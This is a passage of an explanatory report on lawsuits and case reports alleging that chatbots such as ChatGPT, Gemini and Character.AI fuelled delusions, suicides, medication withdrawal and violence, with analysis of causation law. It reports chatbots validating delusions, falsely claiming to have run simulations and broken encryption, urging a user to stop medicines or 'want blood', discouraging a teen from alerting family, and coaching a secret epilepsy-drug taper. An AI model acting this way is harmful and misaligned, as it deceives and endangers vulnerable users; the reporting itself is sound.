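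Of all the cases, this one has the strongest evidence that the person would not have made the journey without the chatbot's messages. The persona first suggested meeting and supplied the address, and Wongbandue had no other reason to go. The link between the messages and his fall is weaker, since he could have fallen on the way to any train and nothing in the messages was aimed at harming him. Meta declined to comment on his death, saying only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", a reference to the celebrity with whom it had launched an earlier version. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which did not prohibit them from telling users that a persona was real or proposing to meet them.

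### Eugene Torres's week in the simulation

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions for months without trouble. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times told his story in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, though he had recently been through a painful break-up. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. It asked whether he had ever felt reality glitch. He said he hadn't really, but he did sense something wrong about the world. It soon told him that he was one of a few souls placed in false systems to wake them from within.

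Torres brought up the idea that the world is a simulation, which is familiar from philosophy and film. ChatGPT applied it to him personally and turned it into a plan of action. He said that he was taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and asked how to escape the simulation. ChatGPT told him to give up both medicines, to take more ketamine, which can cause a feeling of unreality, and to have as little contact as possible with other people. He did all of this. Stopping such medicines suddenly can be dangerous. Lack of sleep and ketamine could each have deepened his confusion, so following this advice may have made him more likely to believe what ChatGPT told him next.

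He did not act on everything ChatGPT told him. He once asked whether he would be able to fly if he believed it completely, and it answered that he would not fall, but he never tried. When a message advising him to get mental help appeared and then vanished, ChatGPT explained it as a panicked move by the forces that were holding him. The safeguard thus became part of his delusion, as Gemini's reminders may have become part of Gavalas's.

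After about a week, Torres began to suspect that ChatGPT was lying and told it so. It replied that it had manipulated him and had done the same to 12 other people. It then gave him a new mission, to expose this to OpenAI and to journalists, which is how his log of some 2,000 pages reached Hill. There is no reason to think this confession was truer than ChatGPT's earlier claims, since it agreed with what Torres had by then come to believe. He still thought he was talking to a sentient being. OpenAI told Hill that it was working to reduce ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce "existing, negative behavior". That description fits Torres's case poorly, because he had been taking his medicines until ChatGPT told him to stop.

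### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

In early August 2025, after months of exchanges with ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. His mental health had worsened around the time of his divorce in 2018, according to the complaint that his estate later filed, and he struggled with alcohol. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* listed earlier arrests, including one for violating a protective order and one in February 2025 for drink-driving and related offences.

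Soelberg called his chatbot Bobby and posted videos on Instagram and YouTube of himself scrolling through their conversations. The Online Journalism Awards entry for the Wall Street Journal's coverage mentions dozens of hours of such material. Soelberg chose what to post before anyone died, so no lawyer influenced the selection. But he was proud of the conversations and believed in Bobby, so he had little reason to post replies in which Bobby contradicted him.

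In the exchanges Legal Newsline quoted from the complaint by Soelberg's estate, Soelberg usually offered an observation and ChatGPT told him what it meant. He noticed a glitch during a television news programme and asked about his ability to tell illusion from reality. ChatGPT told him that he was seeing it "not with eyes, but with revelation". When he said he felt that a secret elite was planning to fake an alien invasion, ChatGPT agreed. It also told him that he had brought it to life, that he carried a divine instrument inside him, and that his suspicions that friends wanted to kill him were correct.

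In July the conversations turned to Adams. Soelberg had switched off her printer because it blinked whenever he walked past, and she was upset. ChatGPT told him that the printer was watching him through "passive motion detection and behavior mapping". *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), by Jargon and Kessler, the Wall Street Journal reporters who found the videos, quotes more of the exchange. ChatGPT said his mother's annoyance fit someone "protecting a surveillance asset", and suggested that he disconnect the printer and watch how she reacted. Most people would be annoyed by that, so the test would seem to confirm his suspicion whether or not it was true. When Soelberg said that Adams and a friend had tried to drug him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT replied that it believed him.

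In the public material, the closest ChatGPT came to giving Soelberg an instruction about Adams was its suggestion about the printer. Otherwise, it validated his suspicions, with a great deal of invented detail. Soelberg seems to have voiced most of the suspicions first, including the one about the car. ChatGPT added the technical explanations, which gave the impression that a knowledgeable outsider had looked into the matter and agreed.

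He sought a second opinion from ChatGPT, the same program that had been reinforcing his belief. Jargon and Kessler reported that he once told it he might be going crazy and wanted an outside assessment. It produced a document in the style of a clinical report that put his risk of delusion near zero.

None of the public exchanges between Soelberg and ChatGPT discusses killing his mother or himself, according to Associated Press' *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). No one has published a full log. The estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the complete history, and the lawyers for Soelberg's estate are still seeking the transcripts of the final days. Those could contain anything from a discussion of the killing to a plea to see a doctor. Until they are released, the case shows that ChatGPT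 confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was an enemy before he killed her, but not whether it discussed the killing with him.

The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT ever tried to get him help. Adams's estate alleges that it never suggested a mental health professional. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had encouraged him to contact outside professionals, and the reporters found one public exchange in which it suggested the emergency services after he said he had been poisoned. This exchange can support both accounts, because the suggestion directed him to outside help but didn't encourage him to doubt his belief that he had been poisoned. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress.

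Two estates are now suing OpenAI over the same two deaths. First County Bank, as executor for Adams, filed in a California state court on 11 December 2025 and also named Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as a defendant. Its complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case*, accuses ChatGPT of recasting the people closest to Soelberg as "adversaries, operatives, or programmed threats". Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court on 29 December, alleging that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. His years of trouble before 2025 will make that difficult to prove, although they don't show that he would have turned on his mother without ChatGPT.

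OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because the first was already under way. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He observed that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led to Adams's death is a different question from whether it did so in a way that led to Soelberg's suicide, but he did not rule on either. Evidence from the missing transcripts might well answer only one of these questions. The state case has since been combined with a dozen others against OpenAI in a single proceeding. No later step in either suit was publicly known by early October 2026.

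Jay Edelson's law firm represents both Adams's estate and Gavalas's father (Fortune, 2026). Both complaints describe manufactured worlds and trusted relatives turned into enemies, but some of this similarity may come from how the firm drafted them. The quoted messages are better evidence of a common pattern than the lawyers' descriptions of them.

### Alexander Taylor and the lost Juliet

Alexander Taylor, who was 35 and lived in Florida with his father, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Hill reported that Taylor had used ChatGPT for years with no problems. In March 2025 he started writing a novel with its help, and the conversations turned to whether AI could be sentient. He fell in love with an entity he called Juliet, who he believed lived inside the program. In April he became convinced that OpenAI had killed her.

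The belief that Juliet had died seems to have started with Taylor, and ChatGPT wrote as though it were true. Miles Klee published some of the messages in *He Had a Mental Breakdown Talking to ChatGPT. Then Police Killed Him* (Rolling Stone, 2025). When Taylor wrote of taking revenge on the company's leaders, ChatGPT told him that he should be angry and should "want blood". This went well beyond agreeing with a false claim, because it urged violence, though without naming a place or method. Taylor never went near the people he was threatening.

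On 25 April his father, Kent, told him that the chatbot was only an echo chamber. Taylor punched him, and Kent called the police. Taylor took a knife from the kitchen and said he would make the officers kill him. Kent called again to explain that his son was mentally ill and to ask for officers with non-lethal weapons. While waiting outside, Taylor wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet. It answered that he was not alone and gave details of crisis services. He ran at the officers with the knife, and they shot him dead.

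ChatGPT's last reply was the kind that safety teams want, but it came too late to matter. It is also hard to say how much the earlier replies contributed to his death. Taylor had a serious illness that can cause grief for imaginary people and rage at imaginary enemies without any chatbot. The subject of this episode clearly came from ChatGPT, since Juliet could hardly have existed without it. But a quarrel with his father and an encounter with armed police led directly to his death, and ChatGPT had suggested neither.

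### Instructions and validation

An instruction is easier to connect to an act than validation is, because a reader can compare what the chatbot said with what the person did. Wongbandue set out for an address that the persona had invented. Torres stopped the medicines that ChatGPT had told him to stop, and if the complaint quotes Gemini fairly, Gavalas waited at a cargo hub for a truck that Gemini had made up. Such close matches are very unlikely to be chance, and illness alone would not explain them. A man who becomes psychotic may believe that agents are following him, but that gives him no particular reason to choose that cargo hub on that day.

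Even so, the match between the instruction and the act explains only that act. Gemini sent Gavalas to the airport, but he might have died even without it, since his marriage was in trouble and he may already have been falling ill. He may also have asked for a mission or mentioned the airport first, which only the full log can rule out. Gemini would still have given the instruction, but his own part in it would be larger.

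Validation, unlike an instruction, cannot be matched to a specific act. Nobody can point to a ChatGPT message that Soelberg carried out when he killed his mother. People with paranoid illnesses sometimes attacked relatives they lived with long before chatbots existed, so a killing like this could have happened without ChatGPT. Yet validation may have influenced him more than any single instruction. If Soelberg believed that his mother had tried to poison him, he didn't need to be told that she was dangerous. His estate's case depends on showing that he would not have held that belief, or not so firmly, without months of agreement from ChatGPT, and chat logs cannot directly measure how his conviction changed.

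The users also differed in how vulnerable they were. Taylor had a diagnosed psychotic illness, Soelberg had a long record of crises, and Wongbandue had a brain impairment. No one has reported an earlier psychotic illness in Gavalas or Torres, but this is limited evidence that they were healthy, because there is often nothing to document before a first episode of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Torres was also already taking ketamine when ChatGPT told him to take more. These histories don't establish that a chatbot can produce a delusion in anyone, or that it can do so only in people who are already ill.

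### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from a town near Toronto, is the only one of the six who gave up his belief when given a plain factual correction. He had no history of mental illness. Hill and Dylan Freedman, also of the New York Times, analysed his entire conversation in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). The conversation took up 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million words of it.

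Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about the number pi, at the level of a child's homework. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this insightful, and within days the two were developing a new theory of numbers that change over time. ChatGPT built on Brooks's first vague thought, supplying nearly all the mathematics and the claims that made the theory seem urgent. It falsely claimed to have tested their method in simulations and broken the encryption that protects payments and communications across the internet.

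ChatGPT also urged Brooks to warn the authorities about his supposed discovery and helped him write the messages. He contacted security experts and government bodies, including the US National Security Agency, but almost nobody replied. The warnings had no wider effect, though Brooks lost sleep, skipped meals and later sued OpenAI.

Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for some kind of reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time. He finally described the discovery to Gemini, which he used for work. Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero and explained that language models can produce convincing but false accounts. Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, which, after some resistance, admitted that the theory was not real. He was devastated but no longer believed the theory.

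Brooks seems to have been helped by putting his question in a new conversation, with none of the previous three weeks in it, and not by Gemini being the safer product. Gemini belongs to the same family as the chatbot that allegedly sent Gavalas to the airport four months later. Hill and Freedman also gave parts of Brooks's ChatGPT conversation to a version of Gemini and to Claude, made by Anthropic, and let each carry on from there. Both encouraged the theory much as ChatGPT had.

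Soelberg also asked whether he was deluded, but he asked Bobby rather than a second chatbot. Brooks's recovery is only one case, and it doesn't show that a second chatbot would have helped Soelberg. Brooks wanted to know whether some mathematics was right, which can be checked, and the experts' silence had already given him a reason to doubt it. Soelberg would have had to ask about his mother's intentions. A second chatbot could not have checked those, and he could have described them however he liked.

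## Lawsuits over suicide, medication and attacks

Allan Brooks's suit against OpenAI is one of seven that the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed on 6 November 2025. Four of the seven concern people who killed themselves after talking to ChatGPT. In these suits, and in others over medication and shootings, the person usually had an aim that can be explained without an invented world: to die, to stop taking a drug or to hurt somebody. The parties argue about whether the chatbot strengthened that aim, supplied information for it or should have tried to stop the person from acting on it. In at least one case, the family also says the chatbot gave the person that aim.

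### Two deaths before the suits against OpenAI

The first such death to attract wide attention led to no known lawsuit. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a health researcher in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. He was already desperate about climate change when he began to confide in Eliza. His widow showed the newspaper messages in which Eliza seemed jealous of her and promised him a life together in paradise. He had offered to give up his life if Eliza would save the planet. The widow believed he would still be alive without these conversations. Chai's founders said they had since added a feature that offered help when users mentioned suicide.

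Pierre was in despair before he started talking to the chatbot, and the bargain seems to have been his own idea. Eliza agreed that they would be reunited after death, much as Sarai did with Chail. But the only public evidence is his widow's account and the messages that a newspaper chose to print, and no court has examined either.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In the last exchange she quotes, he asked a character he loved what it would say if he came home right now, and it answered that he should. The New York Times reported that the same character had objected earlier when he wrote openly about suicide. He may have meant death by "home" while the model continued the romance. A safeguard that relies on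 explicit mentions of suicide will miss such a message. The words alone don't show how much the last reply influenced him, because he may already have decided to kill himself.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). She also kept Google and the two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing Garcia, called the decision to keep the founders especially notable.

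Lawyers disagree about how much else she decided. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took care, but it applies only to products, not services. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the order as treating the app as a product where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a guide for defence lawyers, describes the product question as still open. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the conversations had contributed to Setzer's death.

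### Adam Raine and OpenAI's defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. On 26 August, his parents filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI over a death linked to ChatGPT. They allege in their complaint that the chatbot gradually became their son's "confidant and therapist", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

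The state of Oregon repeated the allegations in a later suit of its own. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), which is openly hostile to the litigation, summarises the suit. According to the state, ChatGPT gave Raine practical help with his preparations, helped him hide injuries from earlier suicide attempts and offered to help write a note. When he told it that he wanted to leave a sign of what he was planning where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him.

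That last exchange is more damaging to OpenAI than the offer of a note. Someone who wants to be found is still undecided, and the reply, if quoted fairly, closed off a way for his family to learn of the danger. It resembles an instruction more than flattery. It also matters less who first thought of suicide, because such a reply can remove a chance of rescue either way.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In the filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it questioned whether any "cause" could be assigned to the harm. To the extent that one could, it blamed at least partly Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to bypass its safeguards.

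As with Gemini's hotline messages to Gavalas, the number of referrals is hard to interpret without the messages around them. If Raine worked to get around the safeguards, that suggests a firm aim of his own. But his parents can reply that a safeguard a distressed 16-year-old can talk his way past is the defect they are suing over. According to Bloomberg Government, they also point out that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

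### What a plaintiff has to prove about cause

A plaintiff in a civil suit must show that their case is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. For most of these claims, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective or the company was careless, and that this caused the harm.

Causation has two parts in law, and the first is factual. California juries ask whether the defect or carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. But it ordinarily doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it (the "but-for" test).

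Raine's parents have to prove that their son would probably have lived if ChatGPT had lacked the defects they allege, for example if it had ended the conversation or passed it to a human reviewer. They don't have to prove that he would have lived in a world without chatbots, and they can win even if he had the idea first. But they must show that the missing safeguard would have worked, and a boy cut off by one chatbot could have opened another or gone ahead without one.

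The second part is legal responsibility, which doesn't extend to every consequence of a company's actions. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. One exception is when the wrong caused a mental condition that took away the person's control. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to allege both that the chatbot said terrible things to the user and that it made him mentally ill.

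Four of the November 2025 suits take another approach to the problem, alleging that ChatGPT's conduct broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking such a law can help to establish carelessness, though the plaintiff must still connect the violation to the death. It will be hard to prove that the conduct was deliberate. Nobody has shown that the model intended anything, so the plaintiffs will presumably have to rely on what OpenAI's staff knew and chose to do.

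Even a jury that accepts all this can divide the fault between the company and the user, and no one yet knows how juries will do so. A lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* said that this type of litigation "has not been tested".

### The seven suits of November 2025

Four of the November suits concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin filed the other three, saying that ChatGPT caused them psychological harm. All seven suits blame GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that Raine had also used.

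On the night he died, Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had a weapon and a note with him. According to Oregon's complaint, it told him that he wasn't rushing and was "just ready". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, reports that at about four in the morning, after he had said it was time, ChatGPT told him that he "did good". McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his parents allege GPT-4o caused his mental illness as well as his death. In these messages, ChatGPT plainly approved of an aim that he had stated. A crisis counsellor would certainly have tried a different answer, but the messages can't show whether one at that hour would have changed his aim, or when he formed it.

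OpenAI responded to the November suits in much the same terms it used a month later about the deaths of Soelberg and his mother. It added that it trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and direct people to real-world support.

The seven plaintiffs asked a judge to combine their cases with Raine's. Their lawyers' motion, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users in nearly identical words, including Raine, although the best-known allegations in his case concern suicide, not delusion. The lawyers had to persuade the judge that the cases shared common questions, which gave them a strong reason to make the cases sound alike. The similar wording is therefore very weak evidence that all eight people had the same condition. The phrase may also help the plaintiffs with the rule about suicide as an independent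 act.

The motion also contains plain mistakes. It gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and once dates the Raine suit to 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, recommends the motion as helpful but warns that it is "a partisan presentation".

Plaintiffs quote selectively in their complaints because they have no duty to include messages that help the other side. The company responds with its own selection, such as the 100 referrals in Raine's case. A judge or jury sees the rest only after disclosure, when each party must hand over relevant records. Some complaints go well beyond what the plaintiff knows first-hand. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, states that apart from the defendants' public statements, the allegations rest on "information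 and belief". This standard legal phrase means that the state believes the allegations and hopes to prove them.

### Mathias Habib and the origin of the idea

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, killed himself on 22 April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them with the Social Media Victims Law Center, says he was healthy and had no history of mental health problems. It says that ChatGPT, "unprompted", drew him into discussions of philosophy and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would free him. If that account is accurate, the idea of killing himself came from ChatGPT.

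In the family's timeline, as told in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias raised the subject of Stoicism himself, which complicates the word "unprompted". For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT occasionally for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, a Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and he began cautiously, by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him from Marcus Aurelius towards Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death even though it knew his age.

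At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later. His parents say nobody warned them in that time, and that on his last night ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

A chatbot can introduce someone to a bleak philosophy without introducing the idea of suicide. Mathias could have met that idea in his own reading, since ancient Stoics wrote about circumstances in which a person might choose to die, and many school reading lists include existentialist books. The dated messages between January and 30 March should show whether ChatGPT raised suicide as a possibility for him before he asked about it. The later allegation about the Instagram post is more concrete and doesn't depend on who raised suicide first, because the log already included his question by then.

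According to the family, police found no mental illness or family conflict and named long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. The lawyers' release mentions only the first of these findings. Investigators can rule out a known illness or an open quarrel more easily than a teenager's hidden depression, and the police view that the discussions contributed is an opinion. LBCI's report includes no response from OpenAI. This is the clearest allegation in any of the suicide cases that the aim came from the chatbot, but only the family's account is public so far.

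### Bowen Wan's 25-day plan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14. In November 2025 Amazon told her that her job would end in February. She worried that her anti-seizure medicine was affecting her speech and concentration in job interviews, and in January she asked ChatGPT about reducing it.

ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. The woman's parents allege that it then wrote a day-by-day schedule that took her from her full dose to none in about 25 days. No doctor had approved it. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the change at an appointment on 29 January and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it, calling this "a very robust avoidance strategy".

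As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, missing time and not remembering how she had got to bed. ChatGPT allegedly attributed this to her brain adjusting. On 9 February she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking, and it allegedly encouraged her to continue. She took her last dose around then, sent her last message on 11 February and died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies and no other cause is found.

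Reporters at The New York Times read Wan's chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the withdrawal at least 158 times, a count reported in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Brooks, too, kept asking whether his discovery was real. Each time Wan raised a doubt, ChatGPT could have sent her back to her neurologist, Dr Nicholas Poolos. He told the newspaper that he would not have considered withdrawing the drug, and that advising her to stop a medicine that was working would have been malpractice.

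Wan already wanted to take less of the drug, and had her reason for it, before ChatGPT gave her any schedule. The schedule, and perhaps the decision to stop completely, allegedly came from ChatGPT. Her case resembles that of Eugene Torres, who also gave up medicines on ChatGPT's instructions, but her parents say she followed a schedule to its end. A test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest normally effective level, which fits their account.

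It is not certain that the withdrawal killed her. Stopping such a drug makes seizures more likely, but people who take their medicine also die suddenly of epilepsy, and Wan had gone on having frequent seizures. IBTimes UK notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused the death. In court, her parents need only show that it more likely than not did, and the order of events gives them a reasonable case: a falling dose, new symptoms, a reported seizure and then death within days. They must also address the possibility that she would have cut the dose without ChatGPT. The 158 expressions of concern help them, because someone so uneasy might well have stopped reducing the dose if ChatGPT had told her to.

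The family's main legal argument extends the copyright argument in Raine's case. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice carries less authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the parents' lawyers write, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A fixed ban on prescription guidance would have drawbacks, since OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, and many of their questions must be harmless. But a much narrower rule could still forbid a plan for secretly stopping an epilepsy drug.

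OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older model, which it has since withdrawn. It said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. In these comments, OpenAI did not dispute the contents of the log. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports an earlier suit, in which the family of college student Samuel Nelson alleges that he overdosed after following ChatGPT's advice on combining substances.

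### Two shootings and an alleged poisoning

In April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and one other person at Florida State University. Chabba's widow is suing OpenAI over the accused man's long exchanges with ChatGPT. He allegedly asked how many victims it would take for a shooting to make national news. In the version Oregon quotes, ChatGPT answered that a smaller number could be enough if the shooting was at an elementary school or a major college. The widow's lawyers quote a similar line about children. The published extracts don't make clear whether these are two answers or two parts of one.

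The answer gave him little information, since it is common knowledge that schools attract coverage, but his question was far more revealing. The widow's lawyers argue that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat. Because they are alleging a failure to detect the threat, their claim would survive even if every answer had been harmless. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage the attack.

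On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed five children and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Oregon's complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence, and internal reviewers recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leadership refused. Oregon took this allegation from a suit that British Columbia has brought in California, so press coverage of Oregon's complaint reports it second-hand. OpenAI said after the attack that it had banned the account in 2025 but had not seen the credible and imminent risk that it required before contacting the police.

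In both accounts, staff considered a report to the police and the company decided against it. The accounts differ over whether that decision was reasonable at the time. Many people, including novelists and frightened teenagers, write violent things to chatbots, and a company that reported all of them would send police to many homes unnecessarily. A recommendation from the company's own reviewers would be much harder to dismiss, if the documents confirm it. British Columbia would then have to show that the police could have prevented the attack. The published summary of these allegations does not suggest that ChatGPT proposed or encouraged the shooting, so the case is more relevant to what companies learn from conversations than to how conversations affect users.

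A third suit over violence concerns an attack that may not have happened. A man in North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Police charged her in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 because the evidence was insufficient, according to the Hindustan Times. He sued OpenAI in October 2026. The dropped charges don't prove that she was innocent, and a civil court could reach a different view because its standard of proof is lower. But the husband must first show that somebody tried to poison him, and then that ChatGPT played a part, so for now the case is not evidence that a chatbot contributed to an attack. The Hindustan Times report doesn't include a response from OpenAI.

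### Where the litigation stands

As of late November 2026, no jury was known to have decided any of the suits described here, and no court to have dismissed one on its merits. Setzer's family settled. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, including Raine's, the seven from November 2025 and the one brought for Soelberg's mother. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's father and the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 until a new judge could take over, which also blocked new attempts to have them dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that the federal suit over Soelberg's own death remains separate.

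New suits were arriving faster than rulings. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 suits on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of presenting a harmful product as safe, especially for children. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon sued in November for at least $2.035 billion (Oregon Attorney General, *AG takes action against Open AI*, 2026). OpenAI replied to Oregon that it would keep working with experts and building safeguards, and that it supports rules for the whole industry rather than one company.

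There is less evidence than the number of suits suggests. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight state complaints, which share outside lawyers. Oregon's complaint relies on the stories of Raine and Shamblin, whose families had already sued. An allegation gains political weight when ten states repeat it, but the repetition doesn't confirm it.

Social media lawsuits are the closest guide to what a jury might do in a chatbot case. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded $6 million, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of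 any of the content found on the platform". Meta expects to win on appeal. All the companies in the next case due for trial settled before opening arguments.

Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have borrowed this emphasis on design, partly because of the First Amendment and partly because a federal law, Section 230, shields websites from liability for what other people post. The approach fits chatbots less well because a chatbot's tendency to agree reaches the user only through the sentences it writes. A jury can consider an endless feed or a late-night notification without reading any posts, but someone has to read Shamblin's last conversation to see what the alleged defect did. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review. If the courts accept that description, the strict liability claims could fail before anyone examines a chat log.

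A jury could find for a family because OpenAI failed to warn parents or should have ended a conversation, without deciding whether the chatbot's words made someone act, who first had the idea, or how much any reply strengthened it. If more cases settle as Setzer's did, the full logs may never become public.

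## What doctors and hospital records report

In August 2023, before any of these lawsuits, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might trigger or sustain delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, he was concerned because the exchange seems real and because few users understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. He had no real cases, so he illustrated the danger with invented patients. One of them stayed up all night with a chatbot working out how to save the planet from carbon emissions, then emailed the plan to Al Gore. Two years later, in *Chatbots and delusions*, he wrote that the warning had been "merely based on speculation" but that later reports had borne it out.

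By then, users and especially their relatives had been writing to him for two years, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He asked doctors to publish case reports, which are detailed accounts of single patients. A case report cannot show how common a problem is, but the doctor writing it can test the patient's blood and ask about sleep, drugs and family history, which logs and complaints often omit.

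### One patient, two episodes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models and understood how they operate. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She first used ChatGPT after a long spell on call that left her with a sleep deficit of about 36 hours. Among more ordinary requests, she asked it whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

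Through another sleepless night she gave ChatGPT details about her brother and pressed it to "unlock" more. Pierre and colleagues read the log, in which ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed online traces of his life and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her, agitated and sure that she could communicate with her brother.

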